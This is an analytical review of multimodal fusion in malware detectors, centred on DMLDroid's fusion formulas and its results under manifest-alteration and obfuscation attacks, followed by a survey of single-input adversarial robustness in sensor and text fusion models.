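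The image view comes from the app's compiled code, which Android stores in DEX files. DMLDroid turns the bytes into a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, with the file's header in red, identifiers and class definitions in green, and the data section in blue. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, then converts the image into 128 numbers. Earlier detectors usually coloured the bytes in order, so a little inserted code could disrupt the whole pattern. Colouring by section is intended to keep the overall layout recognisable after obfuscation has changed the sections' contents.

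The API view starts from the call graph, which can have millions of nodes. The designers kept the 30 API calls that best separated malware from benign apps in their data, plus up to five well-connected neighbours of each. Software walks through this smaller graph and lists the calls in sequence. DistilBERT, a compact language model, then turns the sequence into 128 numbers. The calls appear in the order of the walk, because the app is never run. This view is by far the slowest. A detector using it alone took 33 minutes to score about 5,000 test apps, while detectors using only the manifest or only the image took less than 13 seconds.

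DMLDroid's image and API sequence both come from the compiled code, so an attacker who adds code will probably change both. This makes DMLDroid closer to a two-view detector in terms of what an attacker has to alter.

The designers trained a detector on each view alone, then combined every pair of views and all three views using each of the five methods. This produced 23 models, including the single-view baselines that many multimodal papers leave out.

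### The five formulas

Each view of an app is a vector of 128 numbers, written p for permissions and intents, c for the code image and a for the API calls. The five methods build a fused vector from these in different ways. In every method, a single linear layer then turns the fused vector into a malware score by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results.

Concatenation puts the three vectors end to end:

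fused = [p, c, a]

The final layer has separate weights for each view's 128 numbers, so the malware score is a constant plus one weighted sum per view. The Windows hybrid had the same structure.

Self-attention uses the mechanism at the heart of modern language models. Attention multiplies its inputs by learned matrices to get queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and mixes the values according to how well each query matches each key:

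attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ holds the match scores, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. In DMLDroid, each view attends only to itself, and the three results then go end to end:

fused = [attention(p, p, p), attention(c, c, c), attention(a, a, a)]

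Attention normally assigns weights to the items of a sequence, such as the words of a sentence. In DMLDroid's formula, the sequence has only one item, the view's whole vector, so its softmax weight is always 1. The formula therefore only multiplies each view by learned matrices, which the final layer could do by itself after concatenation. Self-attention defined this way can't represent any rule that concatenation can't, although the two may give different results after training.

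Cross-attention takes the query from one view and the keys and values from the other two:

fused = [attention(p, [c, a], [c, a]), attention(c, [p, a], [p, a]), attention(a, [p, c], [p, c])]

The first block mixes the image and the API calls according to how well each matches the manifest. If the image's match score is 1 and the API calls' score is 0, the image gets a weight of 0.73 and the API calls 0.27. The manifest's numbers enter only the other two blocks. With only two views, each has one other to attend to, so the weight is always 1 and the method again reduces to concatenation. With three views, the paper doesn't specify whether the two other views enter as separate items or as one long item. If they enter as one, the weight is always 1 in that case too.

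Gated fusion computes one number between 0 and 1 for each view, its gate, and adds up the scaled vectors:

fused = g_p p + g_c c + g_a a, where g_p = σ(W_p · p), and likewise for c and a

W_p is a list of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, the same function that produced the Windows hybrid's probability. The fused vector has 128 numbers. Each gate depends only on its own view, and the gates need not add up to 1.

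Dynamic weighted fusion gives each view a relevance score and passes the three scores through a softmax:

s_p = w_p · p, and likewise for c and a

(α_p, α_c, α_a) = softmax(s_p, s_c, s_a)

fused = α_p p + α_c c + α_a a

The weights α add up to 1, so a view can gain weight only if another loses it. The paper also gives a version that concatenates the three scaled vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. The simple sum is a special case of this version.

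Under these formulas the weights change from app to app, because the relevance scores depend on the app's own vectors. The website of its designers' laboratory instead describes *DMLDroid* as giving each view "a single learnable weight". If that means one number that stays fixed after training, every app gets the same weights and the detector can't give less weight to an altered view. The formulas are more detailed than the website's description, but any claim that the detector adapts to an attack depends on the formulas being correct.

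### What each method should do with a corrupted view

Suppose the relevance scores of the manifest, the image and the API calls are 2, 1 and 1. The softmax weights are then 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If an attack on the manifest lowers its score to −2, the weights become 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, so the detector nearly ignores the manifest and shifts its weight to the other two views. With sigmoid gates, the same scores give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.73. The attack lowers the manifest's gate to 0.12 and leaves the other two unchanged.

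Suppose that at full weight the manifest adds 3 to the malware score and the other two views add 1 each, and that the detector flags any total above 0. The attack makes the manifest look benign, so it now adds −4 at full weight.

| Method | Malware score before the attack | After, if the manifest's relevance score falls to −2 | After, if it stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 5.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
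| Gated fusion | 4.1 | 1.0 | −2.1 |
| Dynamic weighted fusion, three views | 2.2 | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| Dynamic weighted fusion, manifest and one other view | 2.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |

Gated and dynamic weighted fusion catch the altered app only if the attack also lowers the manifest's relevance score. If the score stays at 2, they miss the app, as concatenation does. The formulas don't guarantee that the score will fall. Training chooses w_p to reduce errors on ordinary apps, none of which have been tampered with, so the score measures how useful similar manifests were in the training data. An altered manifest resembles a benign app's manifest, and the detector may have learned to rely heavily on those. If the attack raised the score to 4, the manifest would get 91% of the weight.

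DMLDroid instead emphasizes the number of views. Its dynamic weighted fusion withstood an attack on permissions and intents with three views, but not with the manifest and only one other view. The paper argues that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a pair can never fully ignore a compromised view, while a third view gives the weighting another reliable source to shift to. The example casts doubt on the first half of this argument. With two views scored 2 and 1, the same fall to −2 moves the manifest's weight from 0.73 to 0.05, a little more than the 0.02 it keeps with three views, but the pair still catches the app. A softmax never gives any view a weight of exactly zero, however many views there are. If the pairs fail badly, the likelier reason is that the manifest's relevance score didn't fall when the attacker altered it.

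Concatenation should pass on a corrupted view in proportion to the weight the final layer learned for it. DMLDroid warns that this method can leave a detector relying mainly on one view, which is very damaging if the attacker targets that view and harmless if the attacker targets another. Self-attention should behave the same way, since it reduces to the same kind of sum.

Cross-attention has the advantage of comparing one view with another, provided the other views enter as separate items. None of the other four methods does this in the same way. In the code image's block, the code image supplies the query, so the weight on the manifest depends on how well the manifest matches the code. If tampering makes the two disagree, that weight may fall. But training again includes no examples in which a mismatch is a sign of tampering, so the advantage may not appear in practice.

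Dynamic weighted fusion depends on at least two reliable views, as its designers acknowledge, and they did not test it with more than one view altered. A single attack on the app's code could leave fewer than two reliable views, because it would probably change both the image and the API calls.

### Other ways to set the weights

Meng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MalFlows*, also compute weights for each Android app, but let every view affect every weight. Their three views all describe the app's code:

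- the conditions that decide whether a sensitive API call runs
- the paths along which data moves from one API call to another
- the messages between the app's components

Each view becomes 128 numbers. A step called channel attention adds the average and the largest of each view's numbers to get one number per view. A small network turns these three numbers into three scores, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the fused vector is the weighted sum of the views. A mask gives an empty view no weight, but it doesn't protect against misleading evidence, because an altered view isn't empty. The network also has very little information for detecting tampering, since it sees only one number per view.

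On 31,301 unaltered apps, MalFlows was 98.3% accurate, compared with 91.7% to 94.2% for detectors that used one view and 94.5% to 95.0% for those that used two. The gain depended on the fusion method. Adding the vectors without weights lowered accuracy to 95.3%, and self-attention lowered it to 87.2%, below every single-view detector. For one malicious app that the rival detectors missed, the weights were 0.41 for conditions, 0.25 for data paths and 0.34 for messages. Because these weights are fairly even, an attacker who altered one view would still influence the verdict unless the network sharply cut that view's weight.

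Meng and colleagues didn't attack their detector. They expect it to keep working if someone alters a few of the views, because the others still hold evidence, and they argue that such features are hard to change without breaking the app. The Windows hybrid failed to meet the same expectation. The argument about breaking the app is stronger for removing a data path than for adding harmless ones. All three views also depend on static analysis tools, which Meng and colleagues note struggle with obfuscation and with reflection, where an app looks up functions by name as it runs. Either could hide evidence from all three views at once.

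Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) present MIPDroid in *A multimodal fusion method for android malware detection*. The detector combines permissions, API calls and bytecode with dynamic weights, and its training penalises similarity between the views' vectors so that each keeps evidence of its own. On 15,000 apps from 2016 to 2022, it had an accuracy of 97% and an F1 of 92.3, on average 4.1 points above recent fusion methods. Liu and colleagues also report a considerably lower evasion rate under attack. The penalty may explain some of that gain, since views that duplicate each other provide little backup. But it acts on the vectors inside the model, and a single edit to the code could still change both the API calls and the bytecode.

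CorDroid, an earlier Android detector described in *DMLDroid*, combines its models' predictions in a vote weighted by each model's confidence. Its developers tested it on obfuscated apps but not against evasion attacks. Weighting by confidence is risky under attack, because a model that has been fooled may be very confident that the app is harmless.

Howard and colleagues tried attention in Malformer, their four-view Windows detector, but dropped it. Plain concatenation had better accuracy and F1 than the two attention-based methods they tested. Malformer uses adaptive weights only during training, and its fusion is fixed afterward. Each view has its own temporary classifier, and training puts more weight on views whose classifiers make more errors, so that views that learn quickly don't dominate the others.

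Malformer's fused model, which learns a joint representation, reached 98.3% accuracy on the larger dataset, compared with 97.6% for a vote among Malformer's four separate classifiers. On a much smaller dataset, the fused model reached 97.1% and the vote only 81.2%. An operator with plenty of data who feared attacks on one view might accept the 0.7-point loss to get a separate verdict from each classifier, but Howard and colleagues did not test either version against attacks.

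They did test missing views. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.9% without the image, to 94.2% without the audio signal, and to 78.9% without both the image and the call graph. Detectors trained only on text or only on audio reached 93.7% and 92.9%, although on files for which the software could extract every view. A fused model that loses some of its views can therefore do worse than a model trained on one view.

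The same experiment suggests that misleading evidence can do more harm than missing evidence. Howard and colleagues simulated a missing image by replacing the image network's output with zeros, and the rest of the model still worked well. When they instead fed the network an image made entirely of zeros or ones, the image heavily skewed the model's verdict. They suspect that the network had learned to use the padding that fills out images of small files as a signal. The test was informal, and they report no figures.

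Malformer also did poorly on programs from a different collection. It caught 88.2% of the malware, but its accuracy was only 68.2%. About two-thirds of the 18,872 programs were malicious, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 72% of the benign ones. The classifier attached to the call graph was more accurate by itself, at 71.6%, so fusing the views did not improve on the best single view, even though nobody had tampered with the files.

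### Gates that choose experts

Gates also appear in detectors that use only one kind of input. Jithin, Anvin Mariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification*, built Windows detectors in which three neural networks, called experts, all receive the same input. A gate computes a softmax weight for each expert, and the output is the weighted sum:

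output = p₁o₁ + p₂o₂ + p₃o₃

The formula has the same form as dynamic weighted fusion, except that p₁ is an expert's weight and o₁ is that expert's output. Since all three experts use the same data, an attack on the input reaches all of them. The gate can give more weight to an expert that the attack affects less, but no expert has an input that the attack left unchanged.

The detectors had three tasks: naming the malware family, telling packed files from unpacked ones, and separating malware from benign files. Two of the three designs used one gate for all tasks, one with identical experts and the other with differently built experts. The third design had a gate for each task. The researchers trained each design twice, once on the EMBER features and once on the first 1,024 bytes of the file. They tested the detectors on 1,392 malicious programs that software had restructured without changing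 their behaviour. The table shows the share of files for which a detector got all three tasks right.

| Input | Design | Unaltered files | Altered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER features | One gate, identical experts | 94.7% | 86.4% |
| EMBER features | One gate, different experts | 94.3% | 85.8% |
| EMBER features | One gate per task | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| First 1,024 bytes | One gate, identical experts | 95.8% | 93.5% |
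| First 1,024 bytes | One gate, different experts | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| First 1,024 bytes | One gate per task | 94.8% | 93.1% |

With EMBER features, separate gates made the detector much steadier, which Jithin and colleagues attribute to a single gate having to serve tasks with conflicting needs. With raw bytes, the detector with separate gates did slightly worse than the other two, so a gating method that helps with one representation may not help with another. The two inputs were not tested on equal terms. For the test on altered malware, the EMBER detectors had 853 altered files in their training data and the byte detectors had none. That should have favoured the EMBER detectors, yet the two with a single gate still lost more than the byte detectors.

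Almost none of this is evasion in the usual sense. The study counts an attack as successful if the detector gets any of the three tasks wrong, even if it calls a program malware but names the wrong family. Every design correctly classified more than 99% of the altered programs as malware or benign, with either input. The changes were not aimed at the detectors, and they mostly caused errors in naming the family. Jithin and colleagues plan to combine EMBER features and raw bytes in one model, which would give the gates more than one kind of input.

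## DMLDroid under an attack on permissions and intents

The fusion formulas don't show whether gates or dynamic weights would make a detector rely less on an altered view. DMLDroid tested this by changing the manifests of malicious apps and running all 23 of its models on the modified apps.

### The experiment

The team used 16,691 Android apps from the public CICMalDroid 2020 collection. Of these, 12,661 were malicious, including adware and banking malware, and 4,030 were benign. They trained on 70% of the apps and tested on the other 30%, about 5,000. Of the 23 models, three used one view, 15 used two and five used all three.

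The attack changed only permissions and intents, by adding or removing entries common in benign apps. It targeted the manifest model alone, so the changes were not chosen to evade the fused models. Because the apps' code stayed the same, the image and API views should have provided the same evidence as before.

To check that the altered apps still worked, the team ran each one in an emulator and compared its log with the original's. More than 95% kept their malicious behaviour. This is a better check than many studies make, but it covers only behaviour triggered in the emulator.

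### Three views against one

The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy, which together imply that the attack test set contained about three malicious apps for every benign one.

| Detector | F1, unaltered malware | F1, altered malware | Recall, altered malware | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest only | 97.88 | 8.71 | 4.65% | 7% |
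| Image only | 96.50 | 96.79 | 97.93% | 13% |
| API calls only | 91.80 | 93.37 | 95.81% | 28% |
| Concatenation | 98.50 | 76.51 | 62.99% | 5% |
| Self-attention | 98.49 | 45.51 | 29.85% | 4% |
| Cross-attention | 98.71 | 90.66 | 84.19% | 5% |
| Gated fusion | 98.31 | 93.07 | 88.41% | 5% |
| Dynamic weighted fusion | 98.67 | 99.26 | 99.53% | 3% |

All five three-view models beat the manifest model, which the attack targeted. But four of them had a lower F1 than the image model alone, and lower than the API model, the weakest single-view model on unaltered apps. The Windows hybrid that summed API calls and strings showed the same pattern when Rosenberg and colleagues attacked one of its views.

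The five fused models scored within half a point of each other on unaltered malware but up to 54 points apart under attack, so their ordinary test scores did not predict which ones would fail.

F1 is a lenient measure here because about three-quarters of the test apps were malicious. A detector that flagged every app would score about 86, more than concatenation or self-attention scored under attack. F1 also makes the image and API models look better than they are. The image model caught about 350 more of the altered malicious apps than gated fusion did, but it wrongly flagged about 100 more benign apps out of roughly 1,200. With a stricter threshold, it would have raised fewer false alarms and missed more malware. The team didn't compare the models at equal false positive rates, so gated fusion may be closer to the image model than the F1 scores suggest. The gap in recall for concatenation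 and self-attention is too wide for different false positive rates to be a likely explanation.

Dynamic weighted fusion had higher recall and fewer false alarms than every single-view model. It also did better than an any-vote (flagging an app if any model flags it) could have at these thresholds. An any-vote over the manifest and image models would have had at least the image model's 97.93% recall, but it would have flagged between 13% and 20% of benign apps.

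Its false positive rate of about 3% is still high for everyday use, where benign apps far outnumber malicious ones.

### Two views

Each cell of the next table gives F1 on unaltered malware, then on altered malware.

| Fusion method | Manifest and image | Manifest and API calls | Image and API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 98.76 → 44.03 | 98.26 → 77.08 | 95.48 → 96.87 |
| Self-attention | 98.93 → 7.36 | 98.25 → 25.20 | 95.92 → 97.46 |
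| Cross-attention | 98.73 → 30.36 | 97.94 → 42.90 | 96.41 → 97.59 |
| Gated fusion | 98.82 → 55.34 | 98.05 → 89.20 | 95.57 → 97.59 |
| Dynamic weighted fusion | 99.04 → 1.85 | 98.24 → 13.61 | 97.28 → 97.93 |

The model that dynamically weighted manifest and image features had the highest F1 of all 23 models on unaltered malware and the lowest on altered malware. Its recall under attack was 0.94%, or about 34 of roughly 3,600 malicious apps. The manifest-only model, which the attack targeted, caught 4.65% of the same apps. The image-only model caught 97.93%, but the image features had almost no effect on the combined model's verdicts.

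The pairs without the manifest hardly changed under attack, as expected. Leaving out the manifest lowered accuracy on unaltered apps, where four of the five pairs of image and API calls scored below the image alone. Under attack, though, these pairs beat the corresponding three-view model for every method except dynamic weighting.

The last column's entry for gated fusion of image and API calls is doubtful. Under attack, gated fusion has the same recall, precision and F1 as cross-attention but a different accuracy, which can't be right for the same test apps. Gated fusion's recall, precision and F1 don't fit its accuracy, so they are probably a copying error. The true F1 is unlikely to be far off, since the two accuracies differ by only 0.12 points.

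### Does the softmax explain it?

The DMLDroid paper attributes the contrast between 1.85 and 99.26 to the softmax. It argues that because the softmax weights add up to 1, a model with two views can't fully ignore an altered manifest, but one with three nearly can.

Adding a second view that the attack left unchanged usually helped. Adding API calls to the manifest and image raised F1 under attack for all five methods. Adding the image to the manifest and API calls raised it for four methods but lowered it slightly for concatenation, from 77.08 to 76.51.

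The part about weights adding up to 1 is much less convincing, because a softmax over two views can push one weight close to zero, as the previous section showed. If the manifest had kept only a small weight, the image would have decided most verdicts and recall would have stayed high. A recall of 0.94% suggests that the manifest dominated. Gated fusion is a useful check because its gates don't have to add up to 1, so it can shut out the manifest even in a pair, but it still fell to 55.34 with the manifest and image.

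*DMLDroid* reports no weights for altered or unaltered apps, so readers cannot tell whether the manifest's weight fell under attack. The laboratory's summary of the paper can be read to mean that each view has one weight that stays fixed after training. If so, the manifest's weight could not have fallen, and the three-view model's robustness would come from the balance of weights learned in training.

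The dynamic weighted model with all three views wrongly flagged about 3% of benign apps, and the one without the manifest flagged about 9%. The manifest therefore seems to have helped the model clear benign apps, yet a benign-looking manifest did not lead it to clear altered malware. Both facts would fit if the image and API views gain weight when they contain strong evidence of malware, whatever the manifest contains. The softmax would then act somewhat like an any-vote, which flags an app if any one view does. This is a guess, and checking the weights for each app would confirm or refute it.

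The result may also depend on chance in training, perhaps as much as on the fusion formula. Concatenation and self-attention, as the designers define them, can represent the same rules. Yet in the three combinations that include the manifest, their F1 scores were within 0.2 points of each other on unaltered malware and 31, 37 and 52 points apart under attack.

Dynamic weighting was the worst of the five methods in both pairs that include the manifest, but the best with three views. That reversal depends on one model that appears to have been trained only once. Gated fusion was the best method in both of those pairs and second with three views, so its ranking is better supported, although its recall under attack was much lower than the dynamically weighted model's. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how stable the ranking is.

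### Why some scores rose

The image and API models both scored higher on the altered malware than on the original, although the attack did not change the features they use. The three-view dynamic weighted model also scored higher on the altered malware. A likely explanation is that the two tests did not contain the same apps.

The test set should have held about 3,798 malicious and 1,209 benign apps. In the original test, the API model's recall of 92.47% means that it caught about 3,512 malicious apps, and its precision of 91.13% then implies about 342 false alarms. In the attack test, its recall, precision and accuracy are consistent only if there were about 3,630 malicious apps, and they again imply about 342 false alarms. The image and manifest models' figures also imply unchanged false alarms and about 4% fewer malicious apps.

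The missing 4% matches the share of altered apps that failed the functionality check. The team probably left those out, which is reasonable because an app that no longer works is not a successful evasion. But the API model seems to have had trouble detecting the missing apps, since it missed about 286 malicious apps in the first test and 152 in the second.

All of this is inference, since *DMLDroid* doesn't list the apps in each test. Rebuilding an app could also have changed its code slightly. Either way, the effect is small next to the drops of 20 or 90 points in the other models. It matters mainly for interpreting the rise from 98.67 to 99.26, which is not evidence that the detector works better under attack.

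### Two rival detectors

The team also ran two earlier multimodal Android detectors on the same data. *Chimera* is a hybrid detector that combines permissions and intents, a greyscale image of the bytecode, and the sequence of system calls a running app makes. Its developers trained and tested it on 22,000 apps from another collection, Omnidroid. Its code isn't public, so DMLDroid's designers rebuilt it from the published description, and some features differ from the original's.

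The other rival, from *Detecting Android malware* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combines an app's source code with an image of its bytecode. One pretrained model processes the source code, along with information about sensitive API calls, and another processes the image. Self-attention then joins the results.

The source-code detector had an F1 of 98.69 on unaltered malware and 98.25 on the altered apps. It doesn't use permissions or intents, so the attack didn't change its inputs. Its result isn't evidence that its fusion method resists attack, but it shows that leaving out the attacked features was a better defence than four of DMLDroid's five methods of fusing them.

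Chimera's result is harder to explain. Its F1 fell only from 95.01 to 93.67, although it uses permissions and intents. DMLDroid attributes the drop to Chimera's simple concatenation, which can't compensate for an altered view. But DMLDroid's own three-view concatenation model lost 22 points under the same attack, and Chimera ended up slightly ahead of DMLDroid's gated model. The rebuilt Chimera may have relied less on the manifest, or it may have encoded the manifest differently, so that changes aimed at DMLDroid's manifest model affected it less. In either case, concatenation alone doesn't determine how much damage an altered view does.

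### Obfuscation

The ranking was different under obfuscation. The team obfuscated the test apps in three ways: renaming classes and functions, rearranging the code and inserting useless instructions, and encrypting strings and other resources. They also combined all three. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Detector | Unaltered | Renaming | Code changes | Encryption | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
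| Manifest only | 97.88 | 97.68 | 97.88 | 97.89 | 97.52 |
| Image only | 96.50 | 96.80 | 92.38 | 96.87 | 96.54 |
| API calls only | 91.80 | 94.86 | 94.59 | 94.59 | 92.14 |
| Manifest and image, dynamic weights | 99.04 | 99.29 | 98.02 | 99.38 | 99.25 |
| Three views, dynamic weights | 98.67 | 99.27 | 99.29 | 99.34 | 98.95 |
| Li and colleagues | 98.69 | 98.77 | 83.91 | 98.97 | 81.77 |
| *Chimera* | 95.01 | 87.27 | 74.94 | 92.14 | 74.76 |

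The manifest model's score barely changed, because Android defines the names of the main permissions and obfuscation does not change them. DMLDroid's five three-view models scored 0.7 to 1.6 points higher, a modest gain over a single-view model that classifies the whole test set in a few seconds.

The same manifest was the easiest view to exploit in the evasion attack. The version that dynamically weighted the manifest and image matched or slightly outperformed the three-view version in three of the four obfuscation tests, but it caught less than 1% of the malware with altered manifests. Resistance to obfuscation therefore did not predict resistance to evasion. A detector can look robust to obfuscation simply because it relies on a view that obfuscation doesn't change.

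The source-code detector failed in the opposite way. Both of its views come from the app's code, so code changes affected both at once, and its recall fell from 98.56% to 73.12%. It had as many views as a detector that pairs code with a manifest, but no independent source of evidence. Chimera lost even more recall despite having three views. The DMLDroid paper attributes this to Chimera's greyscale image, in which small code changes alter the whole pattern.

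DMLDroid's image and API views also come from the code, yet its API model held up under code changes and its image model lost only four points. The designers argue that obfuscation can't alter Android's own API calls, and that colouring the image by section keeps its layout recognisable. They don't compare coloured images with the usual kind within their own model, so it's unclear how much the colouring contributes.

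The obfuscation scores are probably too favourable to all the detectors. The published rates imply that each detector raised as many false alarms in every obfuscation test as in the original one. The image model, for instance, wrongly flagged about 13% of benign apps each time. This would be unlikely if the benign apps had been obfuscated too, so the team probably obfuscated only the malware. Honest developers also obfuscate their apps, and these tests can't show whether a detector would raise more false alarms on those apps. A detector could even score better by treating signs of obfuscation as signs of malware. The designers suggest that encryption may add patterns that help the image model. If the benign apps had no such patterns, this would be an example.

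The rates also imply that 7% to 20% of the malicious apps were missing from these tests, and that the most were missing when the team combined all three kinds of obfuscation. The obfuscation probably failed on some apps. As in the evasion test, the remaining apps may have been easier to classify.

### What the third view costs

The table gives the time that each combination of views took to train and to classify the roughly 5,000 test apps.

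| Views | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest only | 0.65 minutes | 0.12 minutes |
| Image only | 1.58 minutes | 0.21 minutes |
| API calls only | 173.63 minutes | 33.21 minutes |
| Manifest and image | 1.78 to 2.24 minutes | 0.26 to 0.30 minutes |
| Any combination with API calls | 171.24 to 182.56 minutes | 31.73 to 35.48 minutes |

The three-view dynamic weighted model took 31.73 minutes to test, or 0.38 seconds per app. The designers call this practical, which is fair for an app store that checks each new app once. The extra time compared with the faster models would matter more for a phone or a service that scans millions of files. Gated fusion with three views took about 134 times as long as gated fusion of the manifest and image.

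These times seem to leave out preparing the views. The manifest model classified 5,000 apps in about seven seconds, which is too short to have included unpacking them. Building a call graph can be slow, so the API view probably takes longer than reported.

On unaltered apps, the extra time did not improve detection for most methods. With dynamic weighting, adding API calls to the manifest and image lowered F1 from 99.04 to 98.67, and F1 also fell slightly with the other four methods. The case for adding API calls depends on whether they help under attack, and on whether the model that combines the views has learned to use them. An operator worried only about altered manifests could get an F1 of 96.79 from the image model in a tiny fraction of the time, though with four times as many false alarms.

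### Limits and stronger tests

The designers tested on one collection with one training/test split. They acknowledge that they did no significance tests, so differences of half a point to a point between models may be noise. Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 98.66 for the source-code detector in their main test and 94.49 on unseen data, a fall of four points without any attack. DMLDroid led Chimera by 3.7 points on unaltered malware, slightly less than that fall, and had no lead over the source-code detector.

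A more serious limit is that the attack was not adaptive. The apps were altered to evade the manifest model, then tested on the fused models without further changes, so the 99.26 measures how well the three-view model handles changes chosen to fool a different detector. An attacker who targeted the fused model could do better even by changing only the manifest, because the dynamic weights depend on values from the manifest. The study also didn't include a hardened manifest model, such as one trained on altered apps, so it is unclear whether adding two views was a better use of effort than strengthening one.

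The team never altered two views together, although the API view can also be attacked. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025) reports that altered API-call graphs fooled an Android detector that relied on such graphs, and that retraining on altered examples made the detector more resilient. DMLDroid also takes its API sequences from a call graph but processes them differently, so this result doesn't give a failure rate for its API model.

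No other team appears to have repeated the DMLDroid experiment or attacked its fused models directly. The closest test with more than one altered view comes from Liu, Yang and Xiao (2025), in *BinCtx*. Their detector concatenates three views of an Android app:

- an image of its bytecode
- a list of its permissions, components, intent actions and network addresses
- counts of the paths in its call graph that lead to common third-party libraries, such as those for advertising and payments

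BinCtx sorts apps into one benign class, three malware families and three kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as disruptive advertising. Its F1, averaged over the classes, was 94.73. A version that used only the bytecode image scored 85.64, and most of the difference was in the unwanted behaviours. On 400 open-source apps, commercial obfuscation software lowered the full detector's F1 from 90 to 84.

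The team then tested BinCtx on apps from earlier research whose code and manifest had both been altered. BinCtx had an F1 of 77.17. Two detectors that use only bytecode images scored 43.57 and 44.39, and DeepRefiner, which examines an app's XML files and then its instructions, scored 59.57. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the call graph, which starts from the parts of an app that can run and so ignores inserted code that never runs.

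This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the library view helped because the changes mostly didn't affect it. But the team didn't run a bytecode-only version of BinCtx, or one with only the library counts, on the altered apps. The two image detectors were 10 to 15 points weaker than BinCtx's own image model on unaltered apps, so the number of views doesn't explain all of their deficit. The altered apps also predate BinCtx, so nobody had chosen the changes to fool it, and its recall of 73.05% means it still missed or misclassified more than a quarter of the apps on average.

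## Fusion models for images, sensors and text attacked through one input

Only a few malware experiments have altered one kind of feature used by a fused detector and left the others intact. Researchers who work with images, sound and sensor readings have studied this situation more systematically. Self-driving cars gave them a practical reason, because a camera fails in the dark while LIDAR, which measures distance with laser light, keeps working. They use the term single-source robustness for a model's ability to answer correctly when one input is faulty or altered and the others are sound.

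### One altered input against two sound ones

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, ran what they believe were the first experiments on single-source robustness against deliberate attack. They chose three tasks with three inputs each:

- naming the action in a kitchen video from images, motion and sound
- finding cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a street scene from a camera image and two depth maps, one from LIDAR and one from a pair of cameras
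- judging whether a film reviewer's remarks are positive or negative from sound, video and text

They used full knowledge of the model to choose small changes to one input and left the other two unchanged. The table shows accuracy for the kitchen and review tasks, and average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) for cars. The last column gives the score of a model that never uses the altered input.

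| Task | Altered input | Concatenation | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | None | 30.2 | |
| | Images | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Cars | None | 93.5 | |
| | Camera | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| | LIDAR depth | 1.6 | 93.2 |
| | Two-camera depth | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | None | 79.8 | |
| | Sound | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 51.2 | 73.4 |
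| | Text | 39.5 | 69.8 |

The kitchen scores are low even without an attack because the model must choose the right verb from 126 and the right noun from 331. In the car results, any two of the three inputs were enough to score above 90, yet altering the third lowered the fused model's score to below 15.

Averaging the outputs of three separate models did no better, and the car score fell from 93.6 to between 3.1 and 12.6. An average doesn't limit how extreme one model's output can be, so one badly fooled model can outweigh two that are moderately right. On the kitchen and street tasks, the fused models did little better under attack than a model given only the altered input.

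### Why clean data cannot teach it

In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) had already used a linear model to explain part of the problem. Suppose a camera and a LIDAR each record one quantity that the other misses, and both record a third. The correct answer is the sum of the two unshared quantities plus ten times the shared one.

A model that fuses a camera and a LIDAR can take a quantity they both record from either one, and it is correct on clean data as long as its two weights on that quantity add up to 10. One model might put 9 on the camera and 1 on the LIDAR, and another 5 on each. Each sensor also records a quantity of its own, which both models give a weight of 1. If a fault adds 1 to everything the camera records, the first model is wrong by 1 + 9 = 10 and the second by 1 + 5 = 6. If the LIDAR has the same fault instead, the errors are 2 and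 6. Accuracy on clean data therefore doesn't reveal that the first model depends heavily on the camera.

When a camera and a LIDAR measure the same quantity, splitting its weight evenly between them isn't always best. Suppose a model puts a weight of 1 on a quantity only the camera measures, 3 on one only the LIDAR measures and 4 on the one they share, and random noise with a variance of 1 affects one sensor at a time. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared weights on the noisy sensor. Splitting the shared weight 2 and 2 gives an error of 5 when the camera is noisy and 13 when the LIDAR is. Putting 3 on the camera and 1 on the LIDAR gives 10 in both cases, so the worst case is smaller. Adding noise to both sensors at once during training leads to the even split, so it does not prepare the model for a fault in one sensor. Kim and Ghosh instead trained models on whichever single-sensor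 fault currently caused the largest error.

They tested this on a detector that finds cars in three dimensions from a camera and LIDAR. On the easiest scenes, the ordinary detector scored 76.4 on clean data and 47.4 when noise corrupted whichever source lowered the score more. Their training raised the score under noise to 71.7 and left the clean score almost unchanged at 76.3. On scenes of moderate difficulty, the score under noise rose from 41.8 to 62.1, but the clean score fell from 72.7 to 67.1. Random noise is much milder than an attack. When Yang, Lin and colleagues adapted the method to their own street task and trained it on altered inputs, the resulting model scored below 10 for cars under attack.

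### Models that come to prefer one input

Training also determines how much a deep network learns from each input. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that when a simplified two-input network is trained jointly, the inputs compete and the network may learn useful features from only one of them. It learns from the input whose part of the network happens to start closer to useful features, so the outcome depends partly on the random starting weights. In the paper's experiment on classifying products from text and images, the joint model did worse than the best single-input model.

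This may help explain the erratic results in *DMLDroid*, where methods that can represent the same rules scored up to 52 points apart under attack. But *DMLDroid* didn't measure what each branch of its networks had learned.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, connected preference with attacks. For a model that adds up the evidence from two inputs, they proved a lower limit on the size of change needed to alter its answer:

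smallest change ≥ L / √(s₁² + s₂²)

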